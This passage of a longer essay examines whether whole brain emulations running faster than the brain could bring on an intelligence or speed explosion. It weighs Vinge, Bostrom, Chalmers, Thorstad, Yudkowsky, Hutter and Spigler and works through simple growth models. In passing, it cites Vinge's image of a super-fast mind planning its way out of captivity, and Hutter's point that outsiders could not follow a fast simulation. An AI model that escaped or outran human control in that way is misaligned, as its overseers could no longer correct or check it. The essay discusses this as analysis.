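Mouse models are at an earlier stage. The Allen Institute in Seattle built a column of visual cortex from about 52,000 detailed neurons and surrounded it with 179,000 simple ones. The model reproduced several features of real recordings, but researchers later found that its pattern of electrical currents was wrong and had to adjust the connections. Another group trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films. The network predicts how real neurons respond to new films, which makes it a useful simulation, but it isn't an emulation because it ignores the brain's wiring.

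The American programme BRAIN CONNECTS aims to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Schons guesses that a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years, and one of a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion. He guesses that a human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions, but allows for another 20 to 50 years. A network like Fudan's could reach real time in the early 2030s, so computers may run human-sized networks at the brain's speed for a long period without any of them thinking. Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would be a generic human mind and not a copy of anyone.

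### Would a good enough copy think even if nobody understood it?

Sandberg and Bostrom believe a simulation would think like a brain if it had the right parts and local rules. In their view, knowing the purpose of a piece of cortex is logically separate from knowing how its parts are arranged and respond to signals.

The argument relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a general-purpose computer can compute anything a physical system can. If a brain's activity is a computation of this kind, a computer can reproduce it, along with the behaviour it causes. Sandberg and Bostrom add that this doesn't show the computation would be practical.

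The fly model gives their view some support. Beyond that one adjustment, nobody programmed in how the feeding circuit works, yet the wiring produced mostly correct predictions. Experiments then confirmed one of them, that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

During the cat brain dispute, the neuroscientist Jim Olds said that without a theory of cognition, nobody knows which part of the brain is the basic unit to copy. It could be the neuron, the ion channel or something smaller. But researchers can find out without a theory by adding details to a model of a fly or a fish, or removing them, and seeing which ones change its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing this before anyone attempts a mammal.

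A more serious problem is that the data are never complete, and people fill the gaps with what they know about function. Shiu's team set its model's one free parameter using a circuit that biologists already understood. Another team modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. It knew much of the wiring but not how individual neurons behaved, so it found suitable values for their properties by training the model to detect motion, one of the circuit's functions. Nobody could do the same for a piece of human cortex whose function they didn't know. Sandberg and Bostrom are probably right about a perfect copy, but the first human emulations will be imperfect, and their builders will need to understand a good deal about how brains work.

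Researchers will also need to check the result. With no complete recordings of a human brain to compare it with, they would have to rely heavily on its behaviour, such as how it converses and learns new tasks. Speed is very useful for these tests, because an emulation running 1,000 times slower than real time would take nearly 17 hours to give a one-minute answer.

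## Does thinking faster amount to being more intelligent?

Suppose scientists build a perfect emulation of a person. Running it faster wouldn't let it solve anything the person couldn't solve with enough time. But people rarely have enough time, so speed could be very valuable even if it isn't intelligence.

### Vinge's dog

In his 1993 essay, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He wanted to distinguish weakly superhuman minds, which think as people do but faster, from strongly superhuman minds, which are better in some deeper way that he found hard to describe.

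Vinge thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined himself as a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors. The prisoner would surely find a way out after some years of planning, and ten years for him would seem like about five minutes to the captors.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh used the dog example to argue against the singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training as well as speed. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that machines would improve their own intelligence at a runaway exponential rate.

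Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a dog might learn decent chess if someone could train it for thousands of years. He compared the dog to an old Intel 286 processor, which is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it were sped up. This comparison doesn't help much, because somebody has already written a speech recognition program for the processor to run, but nobody knows whether a dog's brain contains anything similar for chess.

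A human brain has abilities that a dog's lacks, so the dog argument has little force against emulations, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also notes. Speed can't supply a missing ability, but an emulated chemist would already know chemistry. At 1,000 times brain speed, the chemist would have a thousand years to think in every calendar year. Walsh's point about experience still partly holds, because the chemist could read and calculate at full speed but could learn from a laboratory only as fast as it produced results.

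Yampolskiy also argues that speed raises intelligence as people usually measure it, because IQ tests have time limits. A fast emulation would score higher than the original person on such a test, but it could answer only the questions that person could answer with no time limit.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, take Vinge's dog to show that some ideas might be permanently beyond human minds, as chess seems to be beyond dogs. A mind with a different architecture might have insights that no human-level mind could find, or even represent, however long it thought.

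Against this, Yampolskiy points out that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything a computer can. In principle, a person could therefore work through a superintelligent program by hand, which a dog could not do. But Carlsmith thinks a machine probably needs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations to do one second of a brain's work, and a person doing one operation per second would take about 32 million years to finish them. An emulation running a million times faster than the brain would still need about 32 years to do the steps by hand, and somebody would have to write the program first.

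### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, co-author of the emulation roadmap, describes three ways a mind could greatly exceed a human one. The table is based on *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for an online reading group, and the entry *Collective superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Form | How it exceeds people | One emulation at a real-time factor of 1 |
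|---|---|---|
| Speed | does what a human mind can do, but much faster | thinks at the original's pace |
| Collective | combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one | is a single mind |
| Quality | does intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all | has the original's abilities |

An emulation that only matches the brain's speed is therefore not a superintelligence of any kind. Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is an emulation on much faster hardware. According to *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes that quotes his book, he thinks an emulation running at 10,000 times the brain's speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right, since four hours at that speed equals about four and a half years at normal speed. But the thesis would have to be in something like philosophy or pure mathematics,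 because an emulation doing biology would still have to wait for cells to grow.

Such speeds seem physically possible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light, and conclude that a brain could in principle compute a million times faster without being any smaller. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a 10,000-fold speedup with existing transistors, even if each spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. That calculation leaves out the time spikes would take to travel across a large machine. No team has reported running a human-sized network even in real time, so 1,000 times brain speed is a long way off.

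*Superintelligence 5* compares one person working at ten times normal speed with ten ordinary people. The fast person can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the usual time, while the ten people find it only a bit sooner than one would. The fast person can generally do whatever the group can by doing the parts of the job one after another, although a group may have more varied knowledge. Speed is most useful when each step of a task depends on the one before.

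Bostrom also thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A fast mind might spend centuries of its own time working out how to build a better mind while a few months pass outside. This is the main way speed could lead to greater intelligence, and it depends on how much of the work is thinking.

### A ten-year problem at three speeds

Take a scientific problem that would occupy one person for ten years, and give it to an emulation of that person running at $s$ times brain speed. If $E$ years of the work are experiments that can't be hurried, the time to a solution is

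$$T(s) = E + \frac{10 - E}{s}$$

| Speed of the emulation | Thought only ($E = 0$) | One year of experiments | Five years of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the brain's speed) | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 1,000 | 3.7 days | 1 year and 3 days | 5 years and 2 days |

The first row shows the case in the popular claim, where nothing changes. The fastest emulation solves the problem in less than a week if thought is the only limit, but if the work also requires a year of experiments, it is not quite ten times as fast as the original scientist. As the philosopher David Thorstad explains in a recent critique of the singularity, if you can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

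Ordinary computing can also be a bottleneck. An emulation running at 1,000 times brain speed would wait 11 months of its own time for a calculation that takes a conventional computer eight hours. So even the work of a mathematician or chip designer who never enters a laboratory might not belong in the "thought only" column.

The emulation could avoid some of these delays. More thought might show that some experiments are unnecessary, which would move a problem from the right-hand column towards the middle one. The emulation could also run experiments in parallel. Suppose the five years consist of ten six-month experiments. If none depends on another's result, the emulation can run all ten at once and finish in about six months. If each depends on the one before, it could still run them at once by including the follow-up experiments for every possible result, but with two possible results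 per experiment that would mean running 1,023 experiments instead of ten.

It could also work on other problems while it waits. In the bottom right-hand case, it does five years' worth of thinking in less than two days and spends the rest of the five years waiting. It could run about a thousand such projects at once, if it had the laboratories and could keep track of them all. Each project would still take half as long as it would have taken the original scientist, but the total output would be enormous.

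That assumes the emulation would stay productive. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, which is a few calendar years at 1,000 times brain speed. The work would also be lonely, because each second of a conversation with an ordinary person would last 17 minutes for the emulation.

### Chalmers's steps from human-level to superhuman AI

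The philosopher David Chalmers has examined the step from equal intelligence to greater intelligence more carefully than most people who rely on it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

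1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise applies only if nothing, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine, prevents machines or people from using their abilities. Even if all three premises are true, AI++ could come decades after the first machine to equal a person.

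Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will behave as intelligently as the original. But he doesn't think this argument shows that we will reach AI+.

The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that is easy to improve so that it makes more intelligent ones. Programming and machine learning seem to qualify, because people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm. Chalmers says biological reproduction does not, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at sex. He doubts that emulation qualifies either, because making an accurate copy more accurate only brings it closer to the original. On his definitions, even a perfect emulation of the most intelligent person alive would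 be AI but not AI+.

Running the emulation faster doesn't change this, because Chalmers assumes speed alone does not count as intelligence. He distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster machine minds design faster hardware, and thinks either could happen without the other. Speed could still bring AI+ sooner. If emulation comes first, he expects emulated researchers, running on fast hardware or in large groups, to help find an extendible method.

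Walsh objects that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve your own intelligence. People find it much easier to get better at one task than at learning in general, and average IQ has risen only slowly over the past century. The warning is reasonable, since a faithful emulation would have the same difficulty. But people have never been able to change their own brains directly and undo any changes that made things worse.

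### Could experiments on an emulation produce a better mind?

An emulation's neurons are data, so researchers could save the emulation's state, change one thing in a copy, give both versions the same problems and compare the results. No experiment on living people can do this, because no two brains are the same and nobody can return a brain to an earlier state. Chalmers argues in *The Singularity: A Reply* that people could build the first emulation by brute force and come to understand it later through such experiments.

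*Superintelligence 5* lists some obvious changes that Bostrom suggests, including using far more components than fit inside a skull, improving memory, and adding specialised software for subjects in which people rely on slow general reasoning. The brain already has something like this for vision. None of these changes is easy. Extra neurons wouldn't come with useful connections, so the emulation would need plasticity to learn to use them.

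Speed would make this sort of trial and error much more practical. Suppose one change in a thousand improves the mind, and each takes a year of the emulation's own time to test. A single emulation running at the brain's speed would need about a thousand years on average to find an improvement, while one running at 1,000 times that speed would need about a year. Doing the same number of tests in a year at the brain's speed would require a thousand emulations.

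These experiments could also do terrible harm. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that if an emulation has the same abilities and conscious experience as a person, it has the same moral status. A bad edit could then leave someone confused or in pain, and at 1,000 times brain speed they would suffer for a year in less than nine hours, perhaps overnight before anyone checked. People might refuse to allow such research. Chalmers thinks unwillingness, whether of people or machines, is the most likely obstacle to a singularity.

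Chalmers replies to another critic that his second premise needs only a small improvement, not a method that people can improve forever. If researchers emulated an exceptionally able person and found even a modest improvement, they might have AI+. This seems plausible, given good emulations and plenty of time. Emulation would then be a route to somewhat better minds, but an intelligence explosion also requires each better mind to lead to another.

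### Thorstad's criticism of the growth assumption

Chalmers's third premise depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

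Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this far too weak. Turing worked when computing was new and the easy ideas were still available, so his success can't show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he wants evidence that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

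Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first prize-winning experiment was fairly simple, but within a decade or so a publishable one involved stacking several perfect sheets and wiring them up flawlessly. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject, not the researcher.

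As with Good's loop, it matters a great deal how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose the first redesign makes a mind 10% more intelligent, on some sensible scale:

- If every later redesign also adds 10%, intelligence doubles in eight generations and is more than 13,000 times higher after 100.
- If the gains halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total never exceeds about 21%.
- If they shrink more slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double.

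Yampolskiy uses a series like the last one to show that growth can continue without limit despite diminishing returns. He is right about the mathematics, but a doubling over 600 generations is too slow to call an explosion.

Thorstad also argues that more computing power brings a much less than proportional gain in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. The evidence from games is weaker than it sounds, because their rating scale is logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Walsh likewise points out that exponential growth in intelligence would look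 linear on a logarithmic scale.

Thorstad accepts that the first brain emulation might lead to a series of quick improvements. For example, programmers could simplify its neurons so that it ran faster, or researchers could scan more people. But he sees no reason to think that such improvements would continue all the way to superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns. Neither example makes any single mind better, since simplifying the neurons adds speed and scanning more people adds more human minds.

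Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has shown the proportionality thesis to be true over many generations, but he doesn't show that progress would stop soon after machines equalled people. The chip industry kept doubling its transistor counts while research became 18 times harder, because it kept increasing its research effort. A workforce that thinks 1,000 times faster would be a huge increase in effort wherever research is limited by thinking. Chalmers similarly writes that even if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

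## When would speed lead to more speed?

If simulated researchers designed computer chips, they would be improving the hardware they run on, and each faster chip would let them design the next one sooner. This loop is the best reason to think that matching the brain's speed could set off explosive progress. It gives a real-time factor of 1 a role that it doesn't have in Good's, Vinge's or Kurzweil's definitions.

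Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in November 1996, first on Extropians, a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, then on a web page he announced in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). *Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), quotes the key passage. Human engineers had been doubling computing speed about every two years. Suppose simulated engineers with the same abilities take over once they run at the brain's speed. Their first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year. Yudkowsky continued the series with "Six months - three months - 1.5 months ... Singularity."

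In years, the series adds up to

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Most of the growth comes at the very end. After three and a half years, the engineers run only eight times faster than at the start. They reach 1,000 times their starting speed about a day and a half before the four years are up, and a million times about two minutes before.

Hutter and Chalmers trace the argument to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), but in his version progress accelerates because a given budget buys more machine researchers, not because they think faster. Once the machines match the human research community, computing costs halve every two years instead of every four. Solomonoff guessed that this would happen around 2025, with the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He didn't expect a real infinity, only growth of at least a hundredfold. He also admitted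 that cheaper computing had always depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor, and that trusting undiscovered ones was "a faith based on performance of the past".

### What the four years assume

Hanson (1996) objected to Yudkowsky's version in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, arguing that computer power isn't the same as being smart and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown why that power should double every two subjective years. A reply in the same thread answers the first objection well enough by pointing out that the researchers are as intelligent as people from the start, so the loop needs only speed.

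The second objection is harder to answer, and Yudkowsky later conceded much of it. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he called the series an illustration of positive feedback and said that it "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for extending the doublings forever, or for assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought the real singularity would come faster, because the series ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's web page predicted a singularity by 2021, and that Yudkowsky has since marked the page obsolete.

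To get four years, one has to assume that:

- simulated researchers do all the work of improving the hardware;
- every doubling takes the same two years of work;
- new chips arrive as soon as the design is finished;
- hardware that is twice as good runs the researchers twice as fast.

The last assumption is already doubtful. The two-year figure comes from Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip. Extra transistors can speed up a brain simulation by providing more processors, but in CerebroSim's half-brain test, each doubling of the nodes made the simulation only about 1.8 times as fast. If every round of work made researchers 1.8 times as fast, the rounds would still add up to a finite time, about four and a half years. But the gain per doubling shrinks as communication between nodes takes up more of the running time, and if the gain falls to almost nothing, each round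 will take nearly as long as the one before.

### Is the brain's speed really the starting line?

In Yudkowsky's series, simulated researchers replace human ones all at once, at exactly the brain's speed. In practice, people would keep working alongside them. Let $S$ be the simulated researchers' speed relative to the brain, which is 1 divided by the real-time factor. If there are as many simulated researchers as human ones, and their efforts simply add up, then

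$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,S\,(1 + S)$$

The 1 in the brackets is the human contribution, which by itself doubles $S$ every two years. The simulated researchers add 10% to the total effort when they run at a tenth of the brain's speed, and double it when they run at the brain's speed. If $S$ starts at 0.1, it passes 1 after 4.9 years and becomes infinite two years later.

Nothing changes abruptly at $S = 1$, where the simulated researchers only match the human ones. The speed at which they do so also depends on their numbers, because ten times as many simulated researchers would match the human effort at a tenth of the brain's speed.

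Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion behaves the same way. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite in 18. The equation above, starting at $S = 1$, gives both figures if human effort alone would double $S$ every 18 months.

The total time also depends on how soon researchers benefit from their own work. In Yudkowsky's version, they speed up only when a new generation of hardware arrives. If small improvements reached them continuously, and no human researchers helped, the total would fall from four years to 2.9, because their speed $S$ would follow $dS/dt = (\ln 2/2)\,S^2$, the square law for finite-time blow-up.

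### If some of the work can't be hurried

Suppose that only a share $f$ of the work speeds up with the researchers. The rest might consist of running experiments, building equipment or waiting for approval. A doubling that starts at speed $S$ then takes

$$2\left[(1 - f) + \frac{f}{S}\right] \text{ years}$$

With $f = 0.9$, the first four doublings take 2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.425 years, and no doubling can take less than 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The speed therefore grows exponentially in the long run but never becomes infinite. Any slow share, however small, sets a minimum doubling time, so the speed can reach infinity in a finite time only if $f$ is exactly 1.

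This rules out a literal singularity, but it makes little difference to the first thousandfold increase in speed. That increase takes ten doublings, which need four years if all the work speeds up and 5.6 years if 90% of it does. If only half the work speeds up, they take 12 years, compared with 20 years if every doubling took two years.

Computers already help to design computers, but so far this feedback has been weak. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, or received sealed computers from ten years in the future. He thought it would be very wrong to expect progress to fall back to the old level in the first case, or to become ten times faster in the second. The engineers would still think at the same speed. But faster hardware would speed up an emulated engineer's thinking as well as the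 calculations.

### Do the doublings get harder?

Yudkowsky's series also assumes that the thousandth doubling is no harder than the first. If each one needs $r$ times as much work as the one before, the times become

$$2 + 2\left(\frac{r}{2}\right) + 2\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)^2 + \dots = \frac{4}{2 - r} \text{ years}$$

as long as $r$ is below 2. At $r = 1.5$ the total is eight years, and at $r = 1.9$ it is 40. At $r = 2$ the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed. Every doubling then takes two years and the growth is ordinary exponential growth. Above 2, the doublings take longer and longer.

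Economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured roughly this quantity for the chip industry in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They added up research spending by Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and more than two dozen other firms, then divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years.

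Those 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings, so $r$ is the 21.5th root of 18, or about 1.14. At that rate, the speed explosion would take about 4.7 years instead of four. On the most conservative measure Bloom and colleagues used, effort rose eightfold, which gives about 4.5 years.

This evidence favours the explosion. Thorstad uses the same 18-fold figure to argue that self-improvement would slow down, but the increase in difficulty is much too small to slow a loop based on speed. To reach $r = 2$, research effort would have had to rise about three-million-fold since 1971. Thorstad's argument works better against an intelligence explosion, because a more intelligent mind isn't necessarily a proportionately better designer, whereas a mind that runs twice as fast does twice as much thinking in a year by definition.

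The historical figure may exaggerate the difficulty. Chip companies increased their research effort mainly by hiring more people, and large groups of researchers can duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues test how much this matters by assuming that output grows only as effort to the power of ¾. The 18-fold increase then shrinks to about ninefold, and $r$ to 1.11. Running the same researchers faster shouldn't cause this duplication, because they would do the same work in less time.

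On the other hand, the spending also covers laboratory equipment and materials, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. The table compares the simple series with versions that allow for slow work, rising difficulty, or both. The last column is based on a guess that the slow tenth of the work gets harder at the same rate as the rest.

| Years taken by | All work speeds up | 90% speeds up | All speeds up, <br>*r* = 1.14 | 90% speeds up, <br>*r* = 1.14 |
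|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 6th | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 10th | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| All ten | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| In the long run | infinite speed after 4 years | doubles every 0.2 years | infinite speed after 4.7 years | doublings get slower |

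Slow work and rising difficulty together hold back the explosion much more than either does alone. The doublings get quicker until the sixth, when the researchers are already more than 30 times as fast as a brain, and then they slow down again. Even so, a thousandfold speed-up takes only about eight years, compared with about 39 years for a team of the same size that always ran at the brain's speed. The chip industry has avoided such a slowdown only by hiring more and more researchers.

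### Factories

Fixed delays are a stronger objection to the explosion than the difficulty of research is. In Yudkowsky's series, the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours. In that time the researchers would have to design a new generation of chips, and somebody would have to manufacture them, install them and move the researchers onto them. If manufacturing and installation always took six months, no doubling could take less than six months, and ten would take nine years. For researchers running at 1,000 times the brain's speed, each six-month wait would last 500 subjective years.

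Thorstad notes that a hardware loop would have to wait for someone to mine the materials, build the factories and the machines inside them, and supply large amounts of electricity, among other things. The cost of a new chip factory has risen into the billions of dollars. He thinks people may well be able to speed up all of these processes, but not to make them all thousands of times more efficient overnight.

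Hutter's scenario assumes that much of this delay can be eliminated. Simulated researchers send blueprints to robot factories, which build better computers and factories faster and faster. Robots could save time, and researchers with centuries to plan each factory would presumably waste very little of it. But longer thought alone can't shorten a step that depends on a chemical reaction or on moving heavy machinery.

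Software gains don't depend on factories. Better software alone made SpiNNaker's cortex simulation 20 times as fast within a year. Simulated researchers could presumably improve their own software and benefit the same day. But a given machine can do only so many operations per second, so these gains eventually run out. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware implausible even with better algorithms. A quick burst of software gains followed by slower hardware growth seems more likely than a smooth series of ever-shorter doublings.

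### How fast could a mind get?

Even without delays, physics would stop the series. Nothing travels faster than light, which is about two million times as fast as signals in the fastest nerve fibres. If an emulation's signals had to travel the same distances as a brain's, it could run at most roughly two million times as fast as the brain.

That is only 21 doublings, but in the ideal series the last would end about a minute before the four years were up. The ceiling prevents infinite speed but doesn't make the explosion any less drastic.

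A real machine would probably hit a limit sooner. The computers that run today's human-scale simulations fill whole halls, and at 1,000 times the brain's speed, even light couldn't cross many of them within one time step. To go much faster, engineers would have to pack the hardware into less space, which makes it harder to keep cool. Thorstad notes that denser chips already need so much energy that they risk overheating. The last 21 doublings came largely from shrinking transistors, but transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so the next 21 can't come the same way.

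Hutter describes two ways of adding computing power. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer until it reaches the best design that physics allows. In an outward explosion, computers of a fixed quality take over more and more matter, spreading at up to the speed of light. Only the inward kind makes a single mind much faster, because signals take longer to cross a bigger machine. Outward growth mainly makes room for more minds, and Hutter thinks it would be more dangerous for ordinary people, who would have to compete with the computers for resources.

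Both kinds must end somewhere, so Hutter doubts that there will be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he says today's computers are very far from the physical limits, and a planet turned into the best possible computer would be close enough to a singularity for most purposes. If engineering problems stopped the process much earlier, he would compare the result to one of Hanson's jumps in the growth rate, or something less spectacular.

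Chalmers combines the speed loop with a loop in intelligence. Suppose each generation of researchers takes two subjective years to produce one that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. In theory, both speed and intelligence would exceed any limit within four calendar years, but speed would grow much faster. After 21 generations, the researchers would be about two million times as fast but only about seven times as intelligent, on whatever scale makes "10% more intelligent" meaningful. So for most of the four years, the combined explosion would be mainly a speed explosion.

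### What would people inside and outside notice?

Hutter imagines simulated people living in a simulated world. If engineers speed up the people and their world equally, the people can't tell from the inside, because their clocks and conversations speed up together. They still double their hardware every two years, as measured by their own clocks. They notice a change only if they look at the real world, which seems to slow down. If their hardware doubled infinitely many times in four calendar years, they would live through an endless future in those four years.

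Hutter compares this to the reverse of falling into a black hole. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by her own watch, while a distant observer sees her slow down and never quite disappear. In a speed explosion, people outside would see the explosion end after a finite time, but people inside would never reach the end.

The people inside the simulation might have little reason to spend decades designing faster chips, because if their whole world speeds up evenly, their daily lives don't change. Hutter argues that competition would still lead them to do so, because people who want more computing power will tend to acquire it, spread and outnumber those who don't. That is plausible for a crowded society of rivals, but less so for a small group of researchers with a fixed share of the machine. They might need a customer outside the simulation who wanted faster results.

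People outside the simulation would soon be unable to follow events inside it. At 1,000 times the brain's speed, about 2.7 years of simulated history would pass each day. Outsiders could record it and watch parts in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind. Hutter thinks the simulation might eventually look like noise to them, partly because perfectly compressed data can't be told apart from random data. They would then be unable to tell whether intelligence had exploded.

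Hutter may overstate the problem for emulations of ordinary people. A slow-motion replay of their lives would show human beings talking and working, even if nobody had time to watch more than a tiny part of it. Hutter himself says that outsiders could understand such replays if the simulated minds differed from theirs mainly in speed. A pure speed explosion would therefore overwhelm people with the amount of history rather than its strangeness, at least until the simulated people developed a culture and science that outsiders no longer understood.

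All this assumes that the simulated world speeds up too. Hutter also considers the case where only the mind gets faster, as with a chip designer who has to wait for a real factory. Such a mind has more time to think about each piece of information it receives. Hutter expects it to make better decisions as a result, but suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from the same few facts.

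### Spigler's "Temporal Singularity"

Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, comes closer than anyone else to defining a singularity by the speed of a simulation. He imagines artificial researchers living in a simulated world that runs faster than the real one. If they speed up science enough to keep improving the computers they run on, thousands or millions of years of their history might pass in a very short time outside, even if they never become more intelligent. Spigler defines the Temporal Singularity as the moment when someone starts a "minimal simulation" that can begin this runaway process.

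A growth rate that levels off would still be enough for this. If 90% of the work speeds up and the doublings don't get harder, the researchers would reach a million times the brain's speed after about 7.6 years. They would then live through a million years in every calendar year, if the hardware allowed it.

Under Spigler's definition, the minimal simulation has to solve problems well enough to compete with teams of human experts. It could do so with faster researchers, better ones or more of them, so a real-time factor of 1 still isn't the threshold. A large group that ran slower than real time might qualify, but a single emulation at the brain's speed almost certainly wouldn't. Spigler also thinks detailed brain emulation is unlikely to be the least compute-intensive way to build general AI, so the highest estimates of the computing it needs may be an upper limit on what each simulated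 researcher requires.

Spigler estimates that the minimal simulation would need between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. The lower figure would be enough to run 100 researchers in real time, or ten at ten times that speed, if each needs Kurzweil's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup>. By this count, Frontier could already run about 170 researchers in real time. Spigler assumes that simulating the world around them adds almost no computation, which is optimistic if they need to test new chips in it.

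Developers already do a simple version of this when they train AI systems in simulated worlds, which often run as fast as the computer allows. Spigler's example is programs that learn to play Atari games from thousands of frames per second on a desktop computer, while people play at 15 to 60. This works because a computer can reproduce an Atari game perfectly. Nobody can reproduce a chip factory that well, and an error in the simulated physics could lead the researchers to perfect a chip that doesn't work in the real world.

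Spigler accepts that this dependence on the outside world may limit how fast the simulations can get. The researchers would still need real experiments, manufacturing and maintenance. He suggests that they work at high speed inside the simulation, send out designs for people to build and test, and use the results in the next round. They could also plan the outside work in great detail and divide it among many people. Mathematics, philosophy and much of computer science would need fewer of these interruptions.

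He expects fast simulations to develop gradually, from today's training worlds to simulated childhoods for more general AI, and eventually to whole societies. This prediction fits the equations better than his definition does. Simulated researchers would speed up the work as soon as they contributed anything useful, so people might be unable to agree on which simulation started the runaway process.

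## How many simulated people could be run, and at what cost?

An emulation running at the brain's speed does one person's work. How much that matters depends on how many emulations the world's computers can run, and on what an hour of their work costs. If an emulation that is twice as fast needs twice as much computing, then

$$N \times s = \frac{C}{c}$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $s$ their speed relative to the brain, $C$ the computing available and $c$ the computing that one real-time emulation needs. A budget that supports 1,000 people at normal speed could instead support ten people at 100 times normal speed. The first real-time emulation shows only that somebody owns a machine for which $C/c$ is at least 1.

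djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates $c$. The estimate starts from a detailed neuron model described by Zanichelli and colleagues and saves most of the work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. One real-time emulation then needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of AI computing. At the central figure of 20,000 chips and $2 per chip-hour, it costs $40,000 an hour, while a senior office worker costs about $200.

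djbinder puts the world's stock of AI computing at the end of 2026 at 40 million H100s or their equivalent. If those chips did nothing else, they could run about 2,000 emulations, roughly the staff of one medium-sized company.

### Where copies can't replace speed

The identity treats 100 people at normal speed and one person at 100 times normal speed as equal, but they are equal only if the work can be shared out. Suppose a project takes 1,000 person-years of thought. Ten of those years consist of steps that must follow one another, and any number of people can share the other 990. The project then takes

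$$T = \frac{10}{s} + \frac{990}{N s} \text{ years}$$

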